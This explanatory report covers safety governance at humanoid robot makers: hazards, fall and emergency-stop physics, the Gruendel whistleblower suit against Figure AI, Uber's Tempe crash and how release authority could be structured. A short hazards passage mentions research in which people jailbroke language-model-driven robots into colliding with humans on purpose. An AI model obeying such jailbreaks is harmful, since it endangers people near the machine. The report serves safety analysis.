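# Safety governance, documentation and transparency at humanoid robot companies

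## What humanoid robots can do to the people near them

A humanoid robot is a general-purpose robot with a roughly human form, usually two arms on a legged or wheeled base. Aisles, shelves and tools already fit the human body, so a robot of about the same size and reach can in principle work among them without the site being rebuilt, but this also puts it near people. Conventional industrial robots mostly operate inside a workcell, an area where barriers or sensors keep people away from a moving robot. Much of robot safety practice depends on that separation, and many humanoid makers want to do without it. The international safety standard for balancing robots is still unfinished, so much depends on safety governance inside each company, which determines who may approve a test or a release, what evidence they need, and what they must record.

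*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the work of a study group at the IEEE, a professional association for engineers. The group decided not to define "humanoid" because the criteria were either so strict that they excluded too many machines or so loose that they excluded none. It collected data on more than 160 models from over 120 companies. The average robot stood 163 cm tall and weighed 66 kg, and nearly all had shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

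### Who makes them and where they are

Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, build most of the world's humanoids. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, including about 9,700 from AgiBot and more than 7,000 from Unitree. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), which brings the total for the first three quarters past 38,000.

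Other counts differ considerably. The research firm IDC's figure for the first half was nearly 25,000, according to Global Times' *China's robotics startup AgiBot completes new round of funding* (2026). The head of a Chinese industry body gave a figure of more than 40,000 for China alone, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The counts probably differ partly because there is no agreed definition.

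Shipments are a poor guide to how many robots work near people. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that only a few thousand of the about 20,000 humanoids installed worldwide last year actually work. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing for 5%, and both uses were still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter.

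The American makers have far fewer machines in customers' hands. IDC's first-half table, which Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026) reproduces, credits Figure, a Californian company, with dozens. IDC describes Agility, Apptronik, 1X and Boston Dynamics as still concentrating on development. What they do have is a scatter of pilots:

- Agility's warehouse robot, Digit, has run for more than 65,000 hours across nine facilities by the company's account, which da Costa, in *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*, relays. Nexithon Technologies found only one deployment that a customer had confirmed.
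- Figure's second model, Figure 02, loaded sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in South Carolina for about 1,250 hours in 2025. BMW put up extra barriers and partitions for it, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.
- Mercedes-Benz is trying Apptronik's Apollo for moving materials in Berlin, and Hyundai, which tested Boston Dynamics' Atlas in October 2025, plans to put it to work from 2028, as Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* recounts.
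- 1X has begun producing NEO, a robot for the home, and plans deliveries outside the United States from 2027 at the earliest. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes that machine, and also recalls a 2024 event at which Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks while people steered part of their work from a distance.

Agility's record of 65,000 hours is the most substantial of these, and is roughly what 31 full-time employees work in a year. That is enough to expose common faults, but it provides little evidence about accidents that happen once in several hundred thousand hours.

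### The hazards

The most obvious hazard is impact, when a moving arm or body strikes someone. A robot can also crush a person, either by closing two of its parts on a hand or by pinning the person against a rack. Softness and low weight help with both hazards. Figure's current model, Figure 03, has textile and foam coverings to reduce pinching, Genbeta reports, and NEO weighs only 30 kg and has a soft body. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) moved the motors of its robot AIR into the torso and drives the arms by tendons, so the arms are light and give way on contact. Robots that do heavy work can be made only so soft and light. Digit 5, which Agility plans to sell widely by the end of 2027, can repeatedly lift 22.7 kg. Holding up that load takes about 220 newtons, and the arms could press on a trapped person with a similar force.

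Unexpected motion is harder to design away because humanoids increasingly run on physical AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. Much of this AI takes the form of learned controllers, which are control software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. In some robots, engineers still write the movements and a trained model only picks their order. In others, a trained model produces the movements themselves. NEO's model, Redwood, controls walking and hand motion together. Nobody can inspect such a model and list what it will do in an unfamiliar kitchen. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting a model trained in simulation to act as intended in the physical world. A person standing nearby has to guess where the arm will go next, and may base that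 guess on how a human would move.

Someone who takes over a robot remotely could cause the same harm deliberately. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which people bypassed the safety restrictions of robots running on language models, known as jailbreaking, and could make the robots collide with humans on purpose. An intruder might also use a control channel that the maker built in. When NEO meets a task it cannot do, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset can drive it, and the owner can also drive it from anywhere. The owner must schedule and approve each employee session, and lights on the robot's head change colour while it lasts. These are sensible limits on 1X's own staff, but whether they would stop an attacker depends on how well 1X has secured the software behind them. There is too little research on this question. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*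 (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety and fewer concerned cybersecurity.

The battery is also a hazard. Lithium-ion cells, the usual choice for mobile machines, can catch fire if a knock or a charging fault damages them, and a humanoid may both fall over and charge fast. Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge, according to techAU, so it charges at about ten times the average rate at which it uses power. And because a humanoid runs on a battery, people cannot stop it by unplugging it from the wall.

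### Why switching off can make things worse

An emergency stop is a control, typically a red button, that a person uses to halt a machine when there is danger. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop, also called a controlled stop, keeps the motors powered while the machine brings itself to rest, then cuts the power. Either usually works for an arm bolted to the floor, because brakes clamp the joints and the base holds the arm up.

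Most two-legged humanoids are dynamically stable, meaning that they must keep actively balancing and may fall if they lose power or control. A standing object stays up without effort only while its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by its feet. A walking robot's centre of mass is outside that area much of the time, and the robot catches itself with the next step. Its knees fold if the power is cut, and it topples if its joints lock mid-stride. Prather and Keller's study group concluded that engineers must assume any locked pose to be unstable, so a humanoid can't be considered safe just because it is braked and unpowered, as a fixed arm can.

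In one form of category 1 stop, the robot sits or kneels before the power goes off. Digit 5 has a sit-down response of this kind. Sitting down requires working motors, sensors and balance software throughout, and one of those may be what failed. The robot can also hit somebody as it moves. The study group sketched a scale of responses that runs from cutting power immediately, through curling up regardless of the surroundings, to looking for a safe way down with enough reserve power in the joints to complete it. At the top of the scale, the robot always holds itself so that it would fall away from people, which would be difficult in a narrow aisle with someone on either side.

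Some makers avoid the problem by using wheels instead of legs. Embodied AI put AIR on wheels, reasoning that factory floors are flat and wheels are more stable. A wide wheeled base can stay upright with the power off, but it is unsuited to stairs and rough ground.

### What a fall involves

Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall. If its centre of mass is about halfway up, at 0.9 m, the energy that a fall to the floor releases is mass times gravity times height:

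E = m × g × h = 129 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 1,100 joules

A 25 kg sack of cement dropped from 4.5 metres lands with the same energy as the falling robot. This calculation overstates the robot's energy by about a tenth, because its centre of mass is still some 10 cm off the ground when it lies flat.

How much of this energy reaches a person depends on where they are. Suppose the robot tips over stiffly, like a plank hinged at the feet. It hits someone standing right beside it early in the fall, perhaps at a lean of 30 degrees, when it has released only about 150 joules. That person may survive the blow, but they then have 129 kg leaning on them and are likely to go down underneath it. Someone kneeling a metre and a half away, or a small child, is in more danger, because the upper end of the robot hits them at up to 7.3 metres per second (26 km/h), with nearly all the energy of the fall. From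 a lean of five degrees, the whole fall lasts about 1.3 seconds, and the second half of the arc takes a quarter of a second. A robot whose knees buckle would land closer to its feet and lose some energy in its joints, so a stiff fall is a bad case, though not an unrealistic one.

The same calculation gives a fall energy of about 530 joules for the average humanoid in the study group's data and 250 for NEO. The speed at the top of the falling robot barely changes, because it depends on height, not mass. Weight also matters after the fall. Prather and Keller warn that even a 60 kg humanoid could trap a toddler or an elderly person. Digit 5 weighs more than five times the 22.7 kg that techAU gives for single-person lifts in American workplaces, so one colleague could not be expected to lift it off someone.

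### From hazard to protective measure

Engineers assess a danger like this through a risk assessment, a documented process of finding hazards, estimating their severity and likelihood, and deciding which ones need reducing. The severity of a fall follows from the calculation above. Its likelihood depends on how often the robot loses its balance and how often somebody is within two metres when it does. The company might then make the robot lighter, keep people farther away, or have it sit down whenever someone approaches. Whatever risk remains after those measures is the residual risk, which somebody has to accept or refuse. A balancing robot always has some residual risk because, as the study group stated, designers can reduce the hazard of instability but cannot remove it.

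Sitting down when a person approaches is an example of a safety function, a specific protective action with a stated reliability. As part of a new safety design, Digit 5 has a separate safety controller that triggers a response if someone comes too close. If sitting down took two seconds, a person walking briskly at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres in that time. To be seated before the person was close enough for it to fall on them, the robot would have to detect them about five metres away, even if they were coming around the end of a shelf.

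Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with whether such functions work when needed. It usually measures the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which must be below one in a million for the most critical functions of an industrial robot. This measure suits a light beam that cuts the power to an arm, but not balance, because a robot can fall on a wet floor with every component in working order. Prather and Keller's group argued that humanoid makers also need a kind of analysis already used for self-driving cars, which covers inadequate behaviour when nothing has broken. The group also found no standard test for whether a balance function works, so each manufacturer has to find its own way to prove that it does.

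### Who is exposed

A robot maker's own engineers are the first people to work near its humanoids, and at some companies they spend the most time near them. Figure has built a thousand humanoids and uses many of them for its own research and AI training, according to *Новые человекоподобные роботы Figure 03 впервые самостоятельно покинули свой завод-изготовитель*, a report from November 2026. Figure says that its production rate has risen 24-fold and that the larger fleet supplies data for developing new capabilities. Its staff therefore work around many robots whose software is still changing, and part of their job is to find out how that software fails.

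Customers' workers usually encounter a later version of the robot, with some training and, so far, often with a barrier in between. Bystanders have no training and no barrier. AgiBot should have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of 2026, among crowds that include children. There are already reports of injuries involving Unitree's G1. In households, people are exposed all day, and there may be no trained person in the building. In an early press trial, NEO nearly fell while a human operator was using it to close a dishwasher. Figure's robots completed 56% of their attempts at chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, but that figure measures usefulness and does not show what happened to the robots, or near them, in the other 44%.

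Two kinds of safety work cover these people. Worker safety is an employer's duty to its workers, which the federal agency OSHA enforces in the United States. Product safety is a maker's duty to those who buy, use or stand near its products. A warehouse employee beside a Digit should have both protections, with the warehouse operator responsible for worker safety and Agility for product safety. A family with a NEO relies on product safety. An engineer testing a prototype relies almost entirely on worker safety, since the robot is not yet a product and any certification would come after the testing.

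## What a former safety chief alleges about Figure AI

Robert Gruendel led product safety at Figure until the company dismissed him on 2 September 2025. He sued on 21 November in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him because he kept warning its executives that the robots could badly injure its staff and, later, its customers. A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, called his allegations "falsehoods" and said Figure would disprove them in court.

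The complaint presents one side's case, and the press coverage relies almost entirely on it, so several articles repeating an allegation are no better evidence than one. This section still covers the complaint in detail because outsiders rarely get any account of safety work inside a humanoid robot company.

### The first months

Gruendel had worked in robot safety for more than 20 years, including some years at Amazon. According to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), Figure offered him the job in August 2024, telling him that safety was a top priority, and he formally started on 7 October.

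The former safety chief alleges that in his first week he found Figure had no formal safety procedures for its robots, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risks. The only other person responsible for worker safety was allegedly an outside contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. These details come from Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, which quotes the complaint at length. If true, the allegation would mean that nobody had written down which hazards the robots posed and which of them the company had accepted, though its engineers may still have thought about safety.

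Brett Adcock, the chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, allegedly took Gruendel's concerns well at first and approved a safety roadmap, a dated plan of the safety work and evidence required before each stage of deployment. But they also allegedly "expressed a dislike of written product requirements". Gruendel says he told them that this was abnormal in machinery safety and worried him as head of product safety.

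A written requirement might be that the arm must stop within 0.3 seconds when a person comes within a metre, which a tester can check. If the requirement exists only in an engineer's head, it can change over time, and nobody can later show that the robot failed to meet it. Some start-ups avoid such documents because the product changes every few weeks and they soon go out of date. That is a real drawback, but Gruendel's position is standard in his profession, and the case for it gets stronger as the machine gets heavier.

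Gruendel alleges that his access to Adcock then shrank. Landymore recounts in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that their safety meetings went from weekly to every two weeks, then monthly, then quarterly, and that several of Gruendel's messages about safety went unanswered. The vice president of commercial also allegedly told him that the company would not follow his safety mandates because Adcock "would shoot us if we did it".

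### The home roadmap and the investors' plan

At the start of 2025, as Figure was turning from factories towards households, Adcock allegedly asked Gruendel "what it would take to put Figure robots in the home". Adcock publicly attributed the shift to progress on Helix, the company's learned model that turns camera images and language into robot movements.

Gruendel says he was worried about the robot's strength and its unpredictable AI. Mike Kalil lists two further gaps from the complaint: the robots lacked a reliable way to detect people nearby, and they had not completed the safety certifications needed for fully autonomous operation. Gruendel alleges that he wrote a second roadmap for the home, published it inside the company and held a meeting about it, which Adcock skipped. He says he then sent Adcock a condensed version and got no reply. Whether Figure adopted any of Gruendel's proposals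 matters more than Adcock's absence or silence, because a chief executive can miss a meeting and still act on the plan.

The allegation about investors is potentially more serious. Thubron recounts in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure asked Gruendel to prepare a safety roadmap for a presentation to two prospective investors. Gruendel alleges that the roadmap helped persuade them to invest, and that Edelberg afterwards "gutted" it, although it was supposed to be "unchangeable". Gruendel says he had warned the executives that downgrading it "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

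The timing of the cut is unclear. VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired* and Thubron both place it in the month when the funding round closed. Landymore dates the round, which valued Figure at $39 billion, to September but puts the cut before impact tests in July, and Gruendel had left by September 2. Most likely, investors committed the money some weeks before Figure announced the round. The order matters because, if Figure had already decided to drop the plan when they committed the money, it let them rely on something it did not intend to do. If it changed its mind afterwards, it may have had an honest engineering reason, such as a test showing that some measure was unnecessary. Gruendel alleges a worse motive for other refusals, saying that leadership blocked several measures because they would have made the robot look less impressive to investors.

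The cut plan appears in the suit as something Gruendel complained about before Figure dismissed him. The suit does not include a fraud claim, and no investor is a party to it.

### The July impact tests

In July 2025 Gruendel tested how hard a Figure 02 could hit. He alleges that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and that the impacts were "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". He also estimated that the force was more than twice that needed to fracture an adult's skull.

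The press accounts give these results as ratios, without the force in newtons or the part of the body that Gruendel had in mind. People feel pain at different forces on the hand, the chest and the face, so "twenty times" depends on which threshold he used. If the measured force was about twenty times the pain threshold and more than twice the force needed to fracture a skull, the fracture force must be less than about ten times the pain threshold. An expert witness for Figure would probably start with those reference values, because the skull claim depends on them as much as on the measurement.

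Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the Figure 02 was defective. Many industrial arms can kill a person, which is why factories put them behind barriers, as BMW did with the Figure 02. The test results are alarming because of a separate allegation that Figure's own employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency-stop controls. Gruendel says he wrote to Adcock on Slack that the robot could inflict "severe permanent injury on humans" and again got no reply. He then told Edelberg that Figure needed to take "immediate action to distance personnel from the robots".

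### The refrigerator, the emergency stop and the missing feature

Gruendel alleges that Figure had no system for tracking near misses, which are events that could have injured someone but didn't, and that he came to believe they were happening. He set up a survey in which employees could anonymously report injuries, near misses and other safety issues. He says some employees began bringing their concerns directly to him instead.

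In the best-known incident in the complaint, a robot allegedly malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator while an employee was standing next to the robot. The punch narrowly missed the employee and left a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the stainless-steel door. We can't infer the force from the gash, since refrigerator doors are usually thin sheet metal over foam, but a blow like that to the face could still injure someone. In another alleged incident, a robot came within two feet (60 cm) of kicking someone in the head.

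Gruendel then pressed for an emergency stop to protect the people who worked near the robots. Figure allegedly cooperated for a while and then largely abandoned the effort, including the certification of the stop. Staff might still have had a stop button, but without certification they would have had no independent check that it worked reliably. Cutting the power to a balancing robot can also make it fall on the person who pressed the button. Figure could argue that a conventional emergency stop was the wrong design for its robot, but it did not discuss engineering in its public reply to the suit.

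Gruendel alleges he discovered in August that a physical safety feature had been removed from the Figure 02 because Edelberg "did not like the aesthetic appearance" of it. According to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, he also alleges in the complaint that nobody on the safety side had approved the removal. The accounts do not identify the feature, so it is unclear how serious the removal was. Losing a padded cover over a pinch point would make the robot less safe. If another part already did the same job, the removal might be harmless, though somebody should have recorded why it was done.

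### The raise and the dismissal

Gruendel alleges that the day after the impact tests, the vice president of growth told him he was getting a raise of $10,000 a year and praised his "continued growth and impact". Kalil dates this review to 29 July. By Gruendel's account, he lost authority within the company through the second half of August. The same vice president dismissed him on 2 September, five weeks after the review and a few days after his most detailed written warnings, which covered the robot's force and the abandoned certification work.

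Gruendel says Figure told him it was dismissing him because of a change in business direction, a reason he calls vague. In November the company's spokesperson gave a different reason, poor performance. In employment cases, a changing reason often counts against the employer because it suggests that neither version is the real one. Innocent explanations are also possible. Managers often soften the reason when they dismiss someone, and the executive who praised Gruendel in July had a title in growth and may have known little about the quality of his technical work.

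Figure can also point to a LinkedIn post Gruendel wrote on 30 June 2025. He said that the company's "safety-forward approach to product development consistently prioritizes the highest risks", and that it had designed what it believed was the safest lithium-ion battery in any humanoid. This praise seems at odds with a complaint alleging months of neglect. But the post was mainly about the battery, which may well have been good, and employees seldom criticise their employer on LinkedIn. The post is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the robots' arms were or who was standing near them.

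### What each side would have to show

Gruendel makes three claims, all under California law. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for disclosing information that the employee reasonably believes shows a violation of law. The disclosure can be an internal warning to a manager or to a colleague with the power to correct the problem. It counts even if giving such warnings is part of the employee's job, and without that rule a head of safety would have almost no protection.

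He would have to show that he reasonably believed Figure was breaking a law or regulation, not just that he believed its robots were dangerous. His warnings about staff most clearly meet this test, because California employers have a legal duty to keep their workplaces safe. His warnings about the home roadmap meet it less clearly, since Figure was not yet selling a home robot and it is hard to identify a law that an unsold product was breaking. The warning about the investors' plan could qualify if he reasonably believed the cut was fraud.

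He would then have to show that his warnings probably contributed to the dismissal, even if they weren't the main reason. If he did, Figure would have to show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. The California Supreme Court confirmed this order of proof in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* in 2022. The test is demanding for Figure because its only publicly known review of him is favourable.

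Section 98.6 protects employees who complain internally about working conditions. DDG explains that if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer produces evidence to the contrary. The 90 days before 2 September began on 4 June 2025. The warnings that followed the July tests fall inside that window. Gruendel's complaints about missing procedures in October 2024 fall outside it, and so do any about the home roadmap from early 2025. He can still use those earlier complaints as background, but the presumption doesn't apply to them.

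The last claim, wrongful termination in violation of public policy, comes from court decisions rather than a statute. Gruendel would have to identify a fundamental public policy, such as workplace safety, and show that his efforts to uphold it were a substantial reason for his dismissal. That is a stricter test of causation than section 1102.5 requires. The claim can support punitive damages, which he is seeking along with lost wages and benefits, compensation for harm to his career, statutory penalties and legal fees. He has asked for a jury trial.

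A court could decide all of these claims without determining whether a Figure 02 can break a skull. Gruendel could win because he reasonably believed the robots were dangerous and lost his job for reporting it, even if his force calculation was wrong. If Figure proved that he was bad at his job, it could win without showing that its robots are less dangerous than he alleges.

Another engineer, Devin Kim, sued his former employer, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and its parent SpaceX in a California state court in June 2026. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by Kim's lawyers, makes the same three legal claims as Gruendel's and adds one under the state's unfair competition law. Kim alleges that a supervisor fired him just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leadership. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for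 comment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. A law firm's commentary, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, suggests that a ruling for Kim could strengthen protection for employees who complain internally instead of going to regulators or the press. A ruling by the state trial court would not bind the federal judge in Gruendel's case, but a decision on appeal might carry more weight.

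### Where the case stands

As of early December 2026, more than a year after the filing, there is no public report of an answer from Figure, a move to arbitration, a ruling or a settlement. Kalil noted shortly after the filing that Figure had not yet responded in court. A defendant in a federal case normally has 21 days to respond after formally receiving the complaint, or 60 if it waives formal delivery, so the case has probably progressed unreported.

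The public would probably see more of the evidence if Gruendel's lawsuit stays in open court. Many technology companies have employees agree to settle disputes through private arbitration. If Gruendel signed such an agreement, Figure could ask the judge to enforce it, and if the judge agreed, most of the evidence would stay private. A confidential settlement would have much the same effect. If the case continues in court, each side can demand the other's documents, and some of those usually become public when the parties attach them to motions or use them at trial.

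### Which allegations documents could settle

Much of the complaint concerns things that leave written or electronic traces.

| Allegation | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Figure had no safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment when Gruendel arrived | Any such document dated before October 2024 would refute at least part of it |
| Figure cut the safety plan after investors had seen it | Dated versions of the plan, the investor presentation, and the date the investors committed |
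| The robot hit with more than twice the force that fractures a skull | Raw force recordings, the test set-up, and the thresholds Gruendel used |
| Figure dropped the emergency-stop certification | Correspondence with the testing laboratory, and internal messages giving the reason |
| Edelberg removed a safety feature for its looks | The design-change record, if there is one, and messages from August 2025 |
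| Figure dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, as it maintains | Criticism of his work dated before his warnings, and messages among the managers who made the decision |

Gruendel's Slack messages and emails should be the easiest to check, since they will show what he wrote, when he wrote it, and whether anybody replied. The quarterly safety reports that Figure promised the public might also help, if it wrote any. Spoken remarks are much harder to check. A jury may have to decide whose testimony to believe about the line about Adcock shooting people and the executives' dislike of written requirements.

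If Figure really had no incident-reporting system, there may be no report of the refrigerator incident. But the employee who was standing there can testify, someone may have photographed the door, and the robot may have recorded its joint movements and camera images. If Figure kept those recordings, they could show what the robot was doing when it punched the refrigerator and how far away the employee was.

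## Who has the authority to stop a test or a release

Gruendel says he could warn Figure's executives but could not make them act. Whether a warning stops a robot depends on whom the company has already authorized to halt a test or approve a release, and on who is told when managers overrule safety advice. No court has tested Gruendel's account, but federal investigators have documented how a company operated without those arrangements.

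### Uber's self-driving unit before and after Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The immediate cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while she streamed a video on her phone. The NTSB also blamed ATG for poor risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and failure to guard against complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching automation that usually works.

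ATG employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager, so the same person was responsible for keeping the test cars running and for deciding when to stop them.

Before the crash, ATG had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking because its radar might interfere with ATG's. It had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, in case the emergency was a false alarm. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Each decision removed a safeguard, and together they left the car dependent on one person's attention. Nobody was responsible for assessing their combined effect. The NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of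 actions and decisions", according to the trade magazine ISHN.

ATG banned phones, encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the ban, and had a camera facing the driver's seat. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings. No colleague ever reported this operator, and once she was working alone, there was no one else in the car to see her.

ATG stopped road testing the next day and resumed nine months later, at lower speeds and with two people in each car. It left Volvo's automatic braking on and installed a camera system that alerts operators when they look away. It also created a separate safety department, led by someone with long experience in the field, and moved operator training and operational safety into it so that they no longer reported to the development and testing teams. A new "concern reporting" procedure let any employee request a suspension of testing, but someone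 else still decided whether to suspend it.

The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the most long-term benefit. ATG expected to need four to five years to put its full safety management system in place. Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in January 2021, so the plan never had a full trial at Uber.

### Worker safety, product safety and the person over both

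The worker safety staff at a humanoid company should see every test plan in advance, including which software the robot will run, how fast it may move and who will stand where. They then set conditions, for example that nobody comes within three metres while the legs have power. The review becomes a formality if the plan reaches them on the morning of the test, or if everybody in the laboratory ignores the tape marking that distance.

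Product safety staff write the risk assessment, set the safety requirements and recommend whether to release the robot. They base this work on the design, the intended use and the faults found in testing and at customers' sites. If they join after the design is fixed, they can do little except add warnings to the manual.

Some work does not clearly belong to either safety team. A prototype on trial in a customer's warehouse endangers the maker's staff, the customer's staff and visitors, and each team may assume that the other is handling the risk. One head of safety should therefore be responsible for both teams.

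The person who can stop a test or a release should report to the chief executive, not to the chief engineer, whose schedule they may have to delay. Their pay and job security matter as much as whom they report to. A head of safety whose bonus depends on the shipping date is not independent, and the company should need the board's agreement to dismiss them. At Boeing, engineers who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf reported pressure from their managers, which shows that a formal role offers limited protection when the company controls someone's career.

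Separation also has drawbacks, because safety engineers who sit apart from the designers hear about decisions late and understand the machine less well. A sensible arrangement is to place them in the design teams but have the head of safety set their pay and review their performance.

### The release review

In a release review, reviewers decide whether a particular version of the robot may be deployed at a particular site. The version includes the software, because a retrained model can change how a robot moves without any new parts. The team requesting the release submits the risk assessment, the test results, and lists of changes and unfixed faults. The reviewers approve the release, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as requiring a barrier. The signed record names the person who accepted the residual risk.

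The heads of engineering and safety should both sign, along with whoever will run or support the robot at the site. Named signatures make it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else checked. At least one signatory has to answer for the whole robot, not just their own component. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early error can change the inputs on which later stages depend. Every part might then pass its own test while the robot as a whole behaves dangerously.

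A review easily becomes a formality once the sales team has promised a delivery date. A company that retrains its models every week also can't hold a full review each time. It could reserve full reviews for changes that affect movement, force, speed, stopping or the detection of people, and let one safety engineer clear the rest. Someone from safety should decide which changes need a full review, because engineers in a hurry will be tempted to call their own changes minor.

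The review should also cover changes in how people supervise the robot. ATG described its move to a single operator as an operational decision, and a review limited to hardware and software would not have covered it.

### Stopping a test, and starting it again

Anyone in the room should be able to halt a robot without asking permission, because a robot can fall in less time than it takes to call a manager. They need training in when to cut the power and when to use a controlled stop. The company also has to decide in advance who may suspend a whole series of tests, for instance when the same fault appears on several robots, and the worker safety lead is the natural choice.

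Restarting a test should require a short written explanation and the agreement of someone outside the team running it. A stop achieves little if the test leader can resume a minute later with the same software and the same people in the same places. Counting the stops is a simple check on whether staff really have the authority to stop a test. If a laboratory tests dozens of unfinished robots for a year and records no stops, its staff probably don't feel free to call one.

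Under automatic rules, stopping a robot doesn't depend on someone having the courage to order it. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose permissions that each cover one robot, one type of task and one site, with a named person responsible. A minor injury or a near miss would automatically suspend the permission, and an injury that needed treatment would revoke it. To earn full status in an institution such as a care home, a robot would first need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in the first 400 hours.

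Nobody has tested the scheme, and Eide and Holt present their numbers as proposals. Suspending a robot's permission after every reported near miss also gives staff a reason not to report one. The rule would probably work better if it were triggered by events that the robot records itself, such as a fall or an unplanned contact.

### When managers and the head of safety disagree

The head of safety should have an absolute veto over a test in progress, since someone may be within reach of the robot and a delay of a few hours does little harm. For releases, a reasonable compromise is that only the chief executive may overrule the head of safety, in writing, and that the board is told every time. An absolute veto over releases as well would be the simplest rule, but a head of safety can be wrong, is little affected by delays and can always ask for one more test.

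When a chief executive goes ahead against safety advice, the safety adviser first writes down the advice and the harm they expect. The chief executive's written reply gives the reason for going ahead, any added precautions, and the date the permission expires. Company lawyers may discourage these notes because an injured person could obtain them in court, but without them a company that had a good engineering reason will struggle to prove it. If every note repeats the same paragraph about the schedule, the notes have become a formality.

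The board should hear directly from the head of safety, at least sometimes without the chief executive present. Directors learn almost nothing from a quarterly slide that marks every item green. At a start-up, the directors are often founders and investors who may gain from an early release, so at least one independent director should receive the head of safety's reports.

Directors have legal reasons to take an interest in safety. After a deadly listeria outbreak, a shareholder of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell sued its directors, alleging that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Many American start-ups are Delaware companies, and a shareholder in a humanoid maker could make the same argument about its board's oversight of physical safety.

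Technicians, contractors and remote operators often notice a danger before any executive does. A protected channel lets them raise concerns without going through their own manager and get an answer, with reasons, by a fixed date. People stop reporting if they don't get answers. Anonymity helps at a large company, but in a team of 50 the details usually reveal who wrote the report. A company that small has to protect people who report by strictly banning retaliation and having someone outside management receive the reports.

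### What a safety management system requires

A safety management system coordinates these arrangements. The NTSB lists four components: a policy that sets out methods and responsibilities, risk management that decides which safeguards are necessary, assurance that keeps checking whether they work, and promotion of safety through training and communication. Two voluntary international standards give humanoid companies more detailed guidance.

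ISO 31101 (*Robotics — Application services provided by service robots — Safety management systems requirements*, 2023) is for organisations that use robots to serve people in places such as hospitals, restaurants and airports. It covers leadership, roles and authorities, risk assessment, planned changes, emergencies, internal audits and management reviews. Under ISO's definitions, a trial counts as a service, and whoever plans and provides the service has overall responsibility for its safety. A humanoid maker that ran its own pilot in a shopping centre would therefore have overall responsibility for the pilot's safety, even if it described the pilot as research.

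ISO states that the standard is not a product safety standard, so following it does not establish that a robot is fit for release. The maker still has to decide that. One of the standard's example performance measures is operating time without an accident, which also improves when accidents go unreported.

ISO 45001, published in 2018, is a standard for managing worker safety that applies to any employer, including one testing prototypes. It requires management to consult workers, protect them from reprisals for reporting hazards, and try to remove a hazard before relying on protective equipment. It covers product safety only where there is a risk to workers or others affected by the work.

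Both standards follow ISO's common template for management systems, which has top management assign authority. The template does not require a head of safety to be independent of engineering, or specify who signs a release or how much risk is acceptable. A company could probably conform to both and still give the final decision to the person who most wants to ship.

### What humanoid companies have made public

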